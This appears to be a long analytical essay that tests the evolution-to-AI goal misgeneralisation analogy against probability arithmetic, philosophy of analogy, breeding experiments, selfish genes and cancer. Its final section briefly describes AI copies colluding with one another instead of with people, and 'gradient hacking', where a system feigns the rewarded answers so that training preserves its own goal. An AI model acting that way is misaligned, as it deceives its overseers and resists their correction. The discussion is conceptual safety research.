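In the table, "the inference" is the step from the human case to the conclusion that an AI system's learned goal will probably differ from its training objective. This is separate from whether the system will do what its designers intended, which it may fail to do even where the inference is weak.

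| Cause | Present in current training? | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|
| No concept of the goal | Mostly absent in language models | Weakens it somewhat, since a system can understand a goal without adopting it |
| Small, indirect genome | Absent | Weakens it, though a close match to a flawed objective may be dangerous |
| Poor information makes intermediate desires useful | Partly, especially in long tasks | Supports it for weak systems and less so for well-informed ones |
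| Environment changed quickly | Yes, but developers can retrain | Little effect on whether a gap exists; supports concern about harm in new situations |
| Culture supplies aims | Yes, through human writing | Supports it, though the resulting aims may be close to human ones |
| Nobody checked the result | Partly, since developers check behaviour more easily than goals | Weakens it as far as their checks can detect the wrong goal |

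## How much a single case can show

The causes that kept fitness out of human goals are only partly present in AI training, and nobody knows which of them mattered most. Even if they were all present, human evolution would still be a single case. It shows that a selection process can produce goals that differ from what it selects for, but nobody can work out from one case how often this happens, just as nobody could work out the odds of surviving a fall from an aeroplane from one survivor.

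### From one case to a frequency

Imagine a large collection of processes that each optimise for something and produce a general planner. Let f be the fraction of them in which the planner's goal differs from what the process optimised for. Someone with no idea what f is might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. The expected value of f is then 1/2 at the start, and after some observations it is

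(gaps observed + 1) / (cases observed + 2).

Human evolution is one case with a gap, so it raises the expected frequency of gaps from 1/2 to 2/3. It would take eight such cases in a row to reach 90 per cent. If the second case had no gap, the expected frequency would fall back to 1/2.

After one gap, the probability that gaps occur less than a tenth of the time falls from 10 to 1 per cent, while the probability that they occur more than nine-tenths of the time rises only from 10 to 19 per cent. One case is therefore good evidence against the view that gaps almost never happen, but poor evidence for the view that they almost always do. Yudkowsky and Soares call a good outcome "vanishingly unlikely", and that claim requires something close to the second view.

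These figures hold only if human evolution is fully representative of AI training. A simple way to discount human evolution is to count it as a fraction of a case. If it counts as a tenth of a case, the expected frequency is 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52. The result is almost the same if human evolution has a one-in-ten chance of being fully relevant and is otherwise irrelevant: 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1/2 is also about 0.52.

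The discount and the prior are both judgements. Another common prior for representing ignorance puts more weight on frequencies near 0 and 1, and with it one gap moves the expected frequency to 3/4. For someone who started with a uniform prior and had already seen eight processes without a gap, the estimate would rise only from 10 to 18 per cent.

### How surprising the human outcome was

A different calculation compares two hypotheses, that gaps are the rule for general planners and that they are not. What matters is how probable the human outcome was under each. Suppose it had probability 0.9 if gaps are the rule. It might still have had probability 0.6 if they are not, because our ancestors had no concept of fitness and the genome had no easy way to attach a reward to one. Starting from even odds, the probability that gaps are the rule becomes

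(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The result depends heavily on the 0.6 and on the starting point. The table keeps the 0.9 fixed and varies the other two.

| Probability of the human outcome if gaps are not the rule | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| 0.30 | 43% | 75% | 92% |
| 0.60 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 0.85 | 21% | 51% | 81% |

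The bottom row fits Pope's view that the human gap was an easily predicted consequence of how evolution works, and the top row fits the view that only a general tendency could have produced it. None of these numbers comes from an experiment, and the calculation also assumes that the opposite human outcome would not have worried people just as much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) raises the more awkward problem that updating a probability requires new evidence, while an analogy usually rests on facts that everyone already knew. Someone who had contraception in mind when they chose even odds would count it twice by updating on it afterwards. The calculation works only for someone who can first estimate what they would believe without the human case, which is hard to do honestly.

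According to the entry, the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that analogies mainly show which hypotheses deserve a noticeable probability before testing starts. If he is right, the evolution analogy mainly gives researchers a reason to start checking trained systems for unintended goals, and it adds little after that.

### What counts as a case

More than eight billion people are alive, and almost none of them aims at inclusive fitness. It is tempting to treat them as billions of cases. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations that a group of similar ones is worth:

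n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of observations and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 1, eight billion people are worth one observation. If ρ is 0.5 they are worth two, and if it is 0.01 they are worth a hundred.

For a question about what natural selection produces, ρ is close to 1 because all living people inherited their drives from the same ancestors. Interviewing another million of them would reveal almost nothing more about selection.

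Each person is a separate case of what learning produces. Turner and Pope favour human lifetimes as evidence partly because people come to value different things, and researchers can look for the reasons. For instance, people blind from birth never receive the rewards that depend on sight, yet they do not seem to care less about others. This suggests that concern for others does not depend on those rewards. Nobody can make such a comparison for human evolution, because it happened only once.

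But people share a brain design, and most grow up among others of roughly equal power, so their lives may be a poor guide to a learner with a different design or far more power. Pope himself writes in a footnote that he doesn't find human learning all that informative, only much more informative than evolution, which he considers a very low bar.

Species that cannot represent fitness provide no evidence about how often gaps occur in planners that can. Selection shaped millions of other species, and as far as anyone knows, none aims at fitness. Putting a million gaps and no exceptions into the first formula would make the expected frequency almost exactly 1. But a tapeworm could not have represented fitness, so it would have lacked the goal whether or not gaps are the rule for planners that can. Its lack of the goal is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses.

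Part of this objection applies to humans too, since our ancestors lacked the concept of fitness. Selection has had almost no time to act on people who have the concept, so the human case cannot show what longer selection would produce.

Including narrow AI systems would have the opposite effect on the count. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue by Zack M. Davis, an optimist called Simplicia cites a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers inspected the network and found that it had learned a real method for modular addition. Doomimir, the pessimist, accepts that training can shape behaviour in this way, but he denies that this supports any general claim about what goals a trained planner will have. The collection contains a great many successes if calculating programs belong in it, but only one case, a failure, if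 it is limited to general intelligences.

### Humans as the only general intelligence

Doomimir prefers the narrow collection. He calls human evolution "our only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence", and thinks its differences from gradient descent do not affect the lesson.

Generality does seem relevant, because neither a tapeworm nor a network that adds numbers could understand the criterion that produced it and choose not to adopt it. In this respect, humans are a better comparison for advanced AI than anything else in nature.

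Humans may be the closest available case and still not closely resemble trained AI systems. They have general intelligence, but they also have a small genome, a long childhood and ancestors who could not have described fitness. With only one case, we can't tell which of these features explains the gap between what evolution selected for and what humans pursue. If octopuses, which have no contact with their parents, had also built a civilisation and ignored their fitness, we would at least know that the gap does not require a human childhood.

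Uniqueness therefore makes the human case more relevant but less informative. It justifies looking at humans first when nothing better exists, but not giving them much weight. Simplicia complains that she was promised empirical evidence and got the same analogy she had heard for fifteen years. Her complaint becomes stronger as trained systems become more general, because humans are no longer the only example.

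### When a similarity supports an inference

One case can sometimes support a general claim. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can predict the melting point of every other pure sample of the same substance. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that such inferences are sound when the experimenter controls the materials and the background knowledge is secure. Neither condition holds for human evolution, so the inference to AI has to rely on the similarity between evolution and AI training.

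Similarity alone is a poor guide to whether two things share a further property. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill later proposed that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in the next is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is no correct way to count properties, and that people who make an analogy choose the ones that suit them. An advocate of the evolution analogy can list similarities such as small steps, a lack of foresight and selection by results. A critic can list just as many differences, and comparing the lengths of the lists would not show whether the analogy holds.

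#### Hesse's causal condition

The philosopher Mary Hesse held that an analogy supports an inference only if the features two things share are causally related to the feature being inferred. Reid's argument fails this test because he had no evidence that moons or rotation cause life. For the evolution analogy, her condition amounts to the third premise, that training shares whatever made humans indifferent to fitness.

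Hesse's condition may be slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in a dozen ways, including its colour and its crooked path. He was right, though he didn't know the cause. But he finished with the words "Let the experiment be made," treating the resemblance as a reason to run a test.

#### Bartha's test

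The philosopher Paul Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, replaces Hesse's condition with two requirements. Someone arguing by analogy must state how the shared features are connected to the further feature in the known case. There must also be no critical difference between the two cases, meaning the new case must not be known to lack anything that connection depends on.

Whether the evolution analogy passes depends on which connection its advocate states. If the connection is the indirectness that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, there is no obvious critical difference between evolution and AI training. The analogy fails if the connection is the genome's inability to point to the concept of fitness, because in that case there is a critical difference.

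Simplicia offers another explanation, that selection gave very sparse feedback. Selection only affected which gene versions spread and did not indicate which drives were good, so the result depended on many accidents of the ancestral environment. Developers, by contrast, can give a network the correct output for billions of examples. If sparse feedback was the cause, the analogy fails for a language model's pretraining but is stronger for long tasks in which the system receives a single score at the end.

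Passing Bartha's test shows only that a hypothesis is worth investigating. He deliberately keeps this separate from how probable the hypothesis is. The evolution analogy can pass the test if its advocates state a cause that might also operate in training. Concluding that a gap is probable requires additional evidence.

#### Norton's local facts

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formal scheme exists. Norton thinks each inference depends on particular facts about the two things being compared. For example, when Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, he concluded that they were mountain tops. The inference was sound because light and shadow work the same way on the Moon as on Earth.

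Galileo understood how shadows work, but nobody has an equally good account of how selection or training forms goals, so it is unclear what fact could play the same role in the evolution analogy. If researchers had such an account, they could apply it directly to AI and would hardly need the human case. The analogy is therefore mainly useful while we don't know how goals form.

### Selective breeding as a source of further cases

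Animal breeders choose a criterion, apply it for many generations and can compare the result with what they wanted, so breeding is an obvious place to look for more cases.

#### Belyaev's foxes

In the 1950s the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. At first, researchers tested about 100 foxes a year and bred from about a dozen of the calmer ones, according to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*. Belyaev's colleague Lyudmila Trut then ran a larger programme. It started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019, *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*). The researchers bred each new generation from the foxes that reacted least fearfully to a hand in their cage.

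By the sixth generation, 2 per cent of the foxes belonged to an "elite" that charmed everyone who met them. Trut reports in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that the share later reached about 70 per cent. The biologist Lee Dugatkin told the magazine that nobody trained the foxes to behave this way and that the change came from genetic selection.

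Belyaev selected foxes for a lack of fear and got it. Many of them also came to seek human company, which is arguably better. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that training for good behaviour will produce a good disposition.

But Belyaev started with farmed foxes, not wild ones. Lord and colleagues trace them to farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century and where the animals were already unusually friendly. Selection increased a disposition that some of the foxes had from the start. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild river otters, few of them bred and he gave up. The fox experiment may therefore be less like training a model from scratch than like the later training of a language model, which strengthens some of the dispositions the model has already learned from text.

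Lord and colleagues dispute the popular claim that selection for tameness also produced floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white fur. If true, it would make the foxes a good example of unexpected side effects, but most of these traits had already appeared on the Canadian farms. Curly tails occurred in 9 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected ones, but both populations were so small that chance could have produced the difference.

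#### Muir's hens

Commercial hens in crowded cages often injure or kill one another. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an attempt to breed hens that would not. Muir housed the daughters of each cockerel together and selected or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed.

| Annual result for the selected hens | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
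|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Unselected hens kept one to a cage had a death rate of 9.1 per cent, so by the end the selected hens survived as well in groups as unselected hens did alone. Because no unselected hens lived in the crowded cages, better care over the years could explain part of the fall in deaths, but the fall was so large that care is unlikely to explain most of it.

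What the breeder measured probably mattered a great deal. Suppose nine hens share a cage, and a bully lays 20 extra eggs a year but causes each of the other eight to lay 10 fewer. The cage loses 60 eggs overall, so a breeder who ranks cages will reject the bully's family, but one who ranks individual hens will choose her. Doomimir claims that selecting the best individual layers produces aggressive hens. Muir's experiment did not test this claim, because it included no line selected that way, but its results are what we should expect if the claim is true.

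Doomimir's other example is an experiment that selected insects for small populations. The breeders might have hoped for insects that laid fewer eggs, but they got insects that ate larvae. Like the bullying hens, these insects did exactly what the criterion favoured, so such cases are evidence of badly chosen objectives, not of a gap between the objective and the learned goal.

#### Adding breeding to the count

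The foxes and Muir's hens count as successes if the criterion was tameness or peaceful laying, since selection produced those traits. They count as further gaps if the criterion was being chosen as a parent, which is closer to fitness, since no fox or hen aims at that. If each experiment counts as a tenth of a case and human evolution as a full one, the expected frequency of a gap is 0.63 when we count the experiments as successes and 0.69 when we count them as gaps, compared with 0.67 for humans alone.

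A discount of this size seems fair, because no breeder has yet produced an animal that could understand what the breeder was selecting for. Genes within an organism and cells within a body may be further cases, though they are even less capable of such understanding than a fox is.

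## Selfish genetic elements, cancer and major evolutionary transitions

Natural selection acts on genes, cells and worker ants as well as on the genomes, bodies and colonies they belong to. Some of these parts spread at the expense of the whole, while others have served it for hundreds of millions of years. They may be further cases to compare with human evolution, depending on which selection process shaped each part and what that process favoured.

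### Genes that cheat at inheritance

Mice and humans carry two copies of each chromosome and put one into each sperm or egg. Each copy normally has a 50 per cent chance of being included, so selection can usually make a gene more common only if its carriers, or their relatives, have more offspring.

A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that raises its own transmission at a cost to the organism carrying it. "Selfish" refers to this effect and implies no motive. According to *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018), biologists first observed such elements almost a century ago but paid them little attention until 1980. Two papers in *Nature* that year, one by Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick and the other by Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, emphasised that a gene can spread whether or not it helps the organism.

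The t-haplotype is a block of genes on chromosome 17 of the house mouse that parents pass on as a unit. A male with one normal chromosome 17 and one carrying the t makes equal numbers of both kinds of sperm, but genes in the block act like a poison that stops sperm from swimming properly and an antidote that protects only the sperm carrying the t. Biologists call this kind of biased inheritance meiotic drive, after meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs.

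*Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* reports that male carriers can pass the t haplotype to up to 99 per cent of their offspring. Breeding tests in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* paired carriers with normal mice. The t was inherited by 89.7 per cent of 175 pups when the father was the carrier and 51.8 per cent of 203 pups when the mother was, about the half expected under fair inheritance.

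With an advantage this large, the t ought to have replaced the normal chromosome long ago. It has not, because pups that inherit it from both parents die or are sterile, depending on the variant. Suppose that males pass it on 90 per cent of the time, that females pass it on half the time and that every pup with two copies dies. If h is the share of adults that carry the t, their share in the next generation is

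h(1.4 − 0.9h) / (1 − 0.45h²).

While the t is rare, its share grows by nearly 40 per cent a generation. It stops growing when two-thirds of the mice are carriers, and by then a fifth of all embryos die. Here too, selection lowers the population's mean fitness.

*The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* reports that carriers make up between none and about 30 per cent of a wild population, so something else must also limit the t's spread. This may be partly because females often mate with several males. Half of a carrier's sperm swim badly, which puts him at a disadvantage when his sperm compete with a rival's. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* links such mating to a fall in the t's frequency in one wild population. Even so, the t has probably existed for 1.5 to 2 million years. Biologists often expect a driver either to spread to every member of a species or to disappear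 once other genes evolve to suppress it, and *Ancient gene drives* treats the long survival of some drivers as a paradox.

Transposons are DNA sequences that can raise their chance of being inherited by copying or moving themselves to new places in the genome. A parent with one copy of a transposon passes it to half its offspring. If the transposon adds a copy to a different chromosome, three-quarters of the offspring will inherit at least one. Nearly half of human DNA comes from transposons, though most of them can no longer move. A new copy that lands inside a working gene can disable it, and some cases of haemophilia began this way. Cells keep most transposons inactive by attaching chemical marks to their DNA or destroying the molecules they use to copy themselves. A few transposons have become useful, including one that gave rise to an enzyme vertebrate immune systems use to rearrange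 their antibody genes.

### The parliament of genes

Some genes can spread even when they harm the organism that carries them, so it is surprising that organisms work as well as they do. In the 1970s the biologist Egbert Leigh suggested an explanation, which he called the parliament of genes. A selfish element that harms an organism also makes nearly every other gene in it less likely to be passed on. Any mutation in those other genes that disables the element will therefore tend to spread, and such a mutation could occur in thousands of places.

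*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models when this happens. A "distorter" is a gene that increases its own transmission by changing some trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. This also reduces the number of offspring, but the distorter can still spread if the gain in transmission outweighs that loss.

Suppose a distorter reaches 70 per cent of its carrier's offspring but reduces their number by 20 per cent. If a normal organism has one offspring on average, it passes a given gene copy to an average of 0.5 offspring. The carrier has only 0.8 offspring on average but passes the distorter to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the distorter spreads.

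Now suppose that a gene elsewhere in the genome can switch the distorter off, but reduces the organism's number of offspring by 5 per cent. An organism with this suppressor has 0.95 offspring, while one with an active distorter has 0.8, so the suppressor spreads too. Scott and West show that, in general, a suppressor spreads when suppression reduces the number of offspring by less than the distortion does. This suppressor would not spread against a distorter that reduced its carrier's offspring by only 3 per cent, but such a distorter would also do little damage.

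Selection tends to make a distorter stronger, because stronger versions usually have a transmission advantage over weaker ones and replace them. Eventually the harm is large enough for a suppressor to spread. The suppressor removes the distorter's advantage, and the distorter dies out. In most of the cases Scott and West modelled, the strongest distorters disappeared fastest.

New distorters keep arising, so the outcome also depends on how many genes would benefit from the distortion. Leigh called this group the "cabal". If it makes up a share θ of the genome, and new distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, then

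average distortion = full distortion × θ / (1 − θ).

Scott and West estimate that about 4 per cent of the genes in a woman's cells would benefit from a sex ratio biased towards daughters. This formula then gives an average distortion of about 4 per cent of its full strength. If half the genome benefited, the distortion would be permanent. The size of the genome and the overall mutation rate make no difference, because they speed up distorters and suppressors equally.

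Evidence from fruit flies supports the model fairly well. Populations with stronger sex-ratio distorters also have stronger suppression, and suppressors have evolved in laboratory populations after researchers introduced a distorter. Crosses between species sometimes produce very uneven numbers of males and females, apparently because the hybrids inherit a distorter without its suppressor. Harmful genes of this sort may therefore be common but inactive.

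The model leaves out selfish elements that benefit without changing any trait of the organism, so it does not apply directly to transposons or the t-haplotype. There is separate evidence that genomes can suppress true meiotic drivers. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 strains of fruit fly for resistance to a driver that kills sperm carrying a particular target sequence. The flies could have evolved resistance by losing the target, but suppressors elsewhere in the genome were widespread.

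Suppressors do not always benefit the whole genome. In yeast, one driver makes a poison that kills spores lacking its antidote, and another gene imitates the antidote. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* explains that this gene protects only the spores that inherit it, so it too gains when the poison kills the others. The yeast is better off than with an unopposed driver, but its other genes do not share the protection equally, whereas in Leigh's parliament they would.

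### Selection among the cells of a body

Nearly all of the tens of trillions of cells in a human body will leave no descendants after the person dies. But during the person's life, the cells meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Mutations make them differ, daughter cells inherit the mutations, and some mutations make a cell divide faster or survive longer. If one cell's line doubles every hundred days, it will reach about a billion cells in eight years, roughly enough for a tumour a centimetre across.

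Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe five kinds of cooperation that a body needs from its cells and match each to a kind of cheating in cancer. They use "cheating" to mean that a cell breaks a rule the others follow and gains an advantage over them, without implying that cancer cells have evolved a strategy for doing so.

| What body cells normally do | What cancer cells do |
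|---|---|
| Limit how often they divide | Divide without control |
| Die when damaged or no longer needed | Survive |
| Specialise in one job | Lose their specialisation and form disorganised masses |
| Share food and oxygen | Use more than their share and attract new blood vessels |
| Maintain the tissue around them | Break it down, which lets them invade |

Complex bodies have evolved from single cells at least seven times, including in animals, plants, fungi and seaweeds. Aktipis and colleagues found reports of cancer or similar growths in most of these lineages, and all the lineages with such growths had cells that had lost their specialisation. The growths seem to spread to distant parts of the body almost only in animals. Plant cells have rigid walls that hold them in place, and plants have no blood to carry loose cells around.

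A tumour's success is usually brief because it dies with its host, but a few cancers spread to new hosts. One has spread between dogs for thousands of years, and Tasmanian devils infect one another with a facial tumour when they bite.

#### Peto's paradox

In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed that species with more cells don't have more cancer, although they should if any cell can start a tumour. Lynch (2025) gives a simple version of the calculation in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*. Many adult cancers require five or six mutations in one line of cells, so the risk should be proportional to body size multiplied by the sixth power of lifespan. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, so their risk should be about 700 billion (1,000 × 30⁶) times as high. That is impossible because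 mice get cancer too.

Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, claimed that there is no paradox. They analysed post-mortem records from 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and found that larger species do have more cancer. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto was puzzled by how little cancer increased with size, and never said the two were unrelated. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, makes the same objection. Lynch concludes that the strict version of the paradox, in which cancer is unrelated to size, is false, but that large animals still get less cancer than expected for their size.

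Nobody in this exchange denies that large animals have better defences against cancer. Butler and colleagues also report that birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size quickly have less cancer than others of the same size, which they take as evidence that defences evolved along with large bodies. Compton and colleagues point out that this measure of size change does not distinguish between increases and decreases, so this finding is hard to interpret.

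#### The elephant's extra genes

The most famous proposed defence against cancer is in elephants. Most mammals have one copy of the gene TP53, which helps stop damaged cells from dividing or makes them self-destruct. *TP53 copy number expansion* reports that elephants have 20 copies, that the extra copies appeared as the elephant lineage was growing larger, and that elephant cells are unusually likely to die after DNA damage. It suggests that the extra copies may have helped elephants become so large.

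Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, tested this explanation against the alternative that the copies spread by chance. The full TP53 protein is a chain of 390 amino acids. The extra copies all descend from one that a mutation had already shortened to code for only 157, and 14 of the 19 now code for 88 or fewer. Nunney found no compelling sign of selection in their sequences, and their number is about what we would expect if a stretch of DNA containing the gene was occasionally duplicated by accident. He also calculated that elephants needed only the equivalent of one or two more cancer-suppressing genes.

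One or a few copies could still be useful. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* presents evidence that one of them can make cells kill themselves. It also cites a survey that found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants, although a true rate of 8 per cent would produce the same result about one time in twenty. For Asian elephants, Compton and colleagues cite malignancy rates from 0.4 to 14.6 per cent, and Butler and colleagues find that the species has less cancer than expected but not exceptionally little. The popular account that elephants accumulated TP53 copies because they needed protection from cancer now looks like a just-so story for most of the copies.

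Defences against cancer also weaken with age. Nunney points to data on ten human cancers showing that the fastest-dividing tissues become increasingly prone to cancer relative to other tissues, but only after the reproductive years. Selection for suppressing cancer is weak at that age because a fatal tumour no longer greatly reduces the number of offspring a person has. The body therefore controls its cells well for about as long as selection on whole bodies has favoured that control.

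### How separate units became parts

The distant ancestors of an animal's cells lived and reproduced alone. When such units combine into a new kind of individual, biologists call it a major evolutionary transition. Other examples include the joining of separate cells into the complex type of cell found in plants and animals, and arguably the evolution of insect colonies with sterile workers. In each transition, selection had to favour parts that gave up their own reproduction, and something had to stop cheats from breaking up the new individual.

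#### Starting from one cell

Most animals begin life as a single fertilised egg, so their cells are nearly identical genetically. Slime moulds form bodies without this bottleneck. Their cells live separately until food runs short, then gather into a body with a stalk that lifts spores into the air. The stalk cells die, so cheats that stay out of the stalk can become more common. Suppose a body contains 50 ordinary cells, a fifth of which join the stalk, and 50 cheats, none of which do. The ordinary cells leave 40 spores and the cheats leave 50, so the cheats' share rises from 50 to 56 per cent.

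If every body grew from one cell, a cheating cell would produce a body made entirely of cheats, with no stalk to lift its spores. A single-cell bottleneck therefore means that the harm a cheating gene does to the body also limits the gene's own spread. New mutations can still arise as a body grows, which is why cancer still occurs. Aktipis and colleagues note that some bacteria cooperate on a large scale by gathering together, so a single-cell start may help without being strictly necessary.

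#### Relatedness

Insect colonies do not develop from one cell, but they usually consist of relatives. If a queen mates with only one male in her life, her daughters are on average as closely related to their siblings as to their own offspring (r = 0.5). *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* explains that even a tiny advantage in rearing siblings could then favour a sterile caste of helpers. There is also evidence that queens mated with only one male when the major groups of social insects first evolved. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* cites a strong association between monogamy and helping siblings in insects, birds and mammals.

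#### Policing

Even close relatives can have conflicting interests. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker who has never mated can still produce sons. Her relatedness to the males in her colony depends on how many mates the queen had.

| Queen's mates (with equal shares of offspring) | Worker's relatedness to her own son | To the queen's son | To another worker's son, on average |
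|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In all three colonies, other things being equal, selection favours workers who lay their own eggs. In the colony with ten fathers, it also favours workers who destroy one another's eggs, because a worker there is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Biologists call this worker policing. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and honeybee workers eat nearly all the eggs that other workers lay. While the queen is alive, only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

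Workers may also police each other's egg-laying because it makes the colony less productive. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* compares this explanation with the one based on relatedness and argues that biologists have paid too little attention to the loss of productivity. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) summarises the result as support for the productivity explanation. Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks later compared policing across many species and concluded that relatedness does predict it. In another comparison, of ten species of wasps and bees, they found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs where policing was more effective. Workers gain little by laying eggs that others will eat, so much of their apparent altruism may be a response to enforcement.

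Restraint sometimes fails in bumblebee colonies. Queens usually mate once, so workers are more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's. Late in the season, workers and queens may eat each other's eggs, and workers sometimes kill the queen. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* describes a species in which workers produce most of the males.

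#### Losing the ability to leave

A part that cannot reproduce independently gains less by defecting. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their original genes have disappeared or moved to the cell nucleus, so mitochondria can no longer live alone. Selection still favors slightly different traits in mitochondrial genes than in nuclear genes, because mitochondria pass only through mothers. In some plants, mitochondrial genes stop the production of pollen, which does not carry them to the next generation, and nuclear genes have evolved that restore pollen production.

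Mutations can reverse such a loss. *Volvox*, a green alga, forms colonies with small cells that swim and large cells that reproduce. Aktipis and colleagues describe mutants in which the swimming cells grow and turn into reproductive cells.

### Conflict between levels and pursuit of a proxy

Counting the t-haplotype and tumours as further gaps, and cooperating body cells and sterile workers as successes, would mix two kinds of failure, although it would make the sample much larger than one.

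| Case | What selection favoured | Does the product do this? |
|---|---|---|
| t-haplotype | Getting into more than half of a carrier's offspring | Yes |
| Tumour cell | Dividing and surviving better than neighbouring cells | Yes, until the body dies |
| Sterile worker | Spreading her genes through relatives | Yes, on average |
| Person using contraception | Passing on genes in ancestral conditions | Not when contraception prevents it |

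A driving chromosome harms the mouse that carries it, but it does what selection among chromosomes favoured. Similarly, a tumour cell harms the body but does what selection among cells favoured. Selection on mice and selection on their chromosomes favour different things, and both affect how the chromosome evolves. Biologists call this a conflict between levels of selection.

Contraception can be explained without any conflict between genes or cells within the body. The sex drive is a proxy for reproduction. It does not spread from brain to brain at the expense of a person's other genes, and contraception does not help it spread. People would still use contraception even if the human genome had no selfish elements and the body had no cheating cells.

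Selection on whole animals could be said to have "trained" cells to limit their division, but a tumour does not show a trained product abandoning that objective. A tumour cell differs from its ancestors because of mutations and selection inside the body. It is more like an AI system that developers train for one purpose and somebody else then retrains for another. If the system ends up serving the second purpose, this shows that the later training worked, not that the original training failed to instil its objective.

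Culture complicates the distinction. An idea that spreads while reducing its holders' fertility, such as priestly celibacy, resembles a selfish genetic element, and a belief in small families might be another example. But an idea has to appeal to desires people already have, and the evolution analogy is mainly about why those desires did not include fitness.

These cases therefore provide little evidence about how often a planner adopts the objective of the process that made it, but they are good evidence about when selected parts keep serving a whole. Parts do so more reliably when they reach the next generation by the same route, when they differ little from one another, when other parts can detect and remove cheats, and when a cheat cannot reproduce alone. Biologists can check these conditions in many species, and have found both lasting cooperation and repeated defection, but they cannot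 do anything comparable for the goals of intelligent species.

### Selection among the parts of an AI system

Writers on AI have mostly used these cases to show that selection at one level can be destructive at another. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky described genes that bias the sex ratio so strongly that a species could die out, to correct the belief that evolution works for the good of the species. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) lists cancer among many cases where competition destroys what the competitors depend on, and Alexander hopes that an AI with human values could end such competition. Neither essay's argument depends on the claim that a trained system will fail to adopt its training objective.

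Hendrycks's argument about competing AI systems is closer to the biology, because it concerns selection among things that developers copy. He considers several mechanisms that made animals cooperate, including relatedness, and warns that they may lead AIs to cooperate with one another instead of with people. This seriously limits how much reassurance developers can take from the major transitions. Thousands of copies of one model are as alike as the cells of a body, so they may cooperate easily. But a body's cells serve the body, and their similarity would not make them serve anyone outside it.

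It is less clear that anything like a selfish gene can arise in a single network during training. Parts of a network do not reproduce. Gradient descent changes every parameter according to its effect on the same loss, so a group of parameters ordinarily gains influence only by helping to reduce that loss. This resembles fair meiosis, in which a gene can spread only through the success of its carriers. A network can therefore learn the wrong goal without any conflict among its parts, as happened with the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin.

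Some designs come a little closer. A "mixture of experts" network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to a few of them. Noam Shazeer and colleagues reported in 2017 that the router tended to choose the same experts repeatedly. Those experts received more training and improved, so the router chose them more often. The researchers added a penalty for uneven use, which works a bit like policing. However, the favoured experts gained through a flaw in how the network divided its work, and training still changed them only in ways that reduced the loss.

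A system that influences its own training would be a closer counterpart to meiotic drive. In 2019 Hubinger used the name "gradient hacking" for the possibility that a system with its own goal might act so that gradient descent leaves that goal in place. For instance, a system that knew which answers its developers would reward could give those answers to avoid being changed. Its goal would then persist as the t-haplotype does, by affecting the process that determines what is passed on. But the t-haplotype arose by mutation, without any understanding of inheritance, whereas a system would probably have to understand a good deal about its training to do this deliberately.

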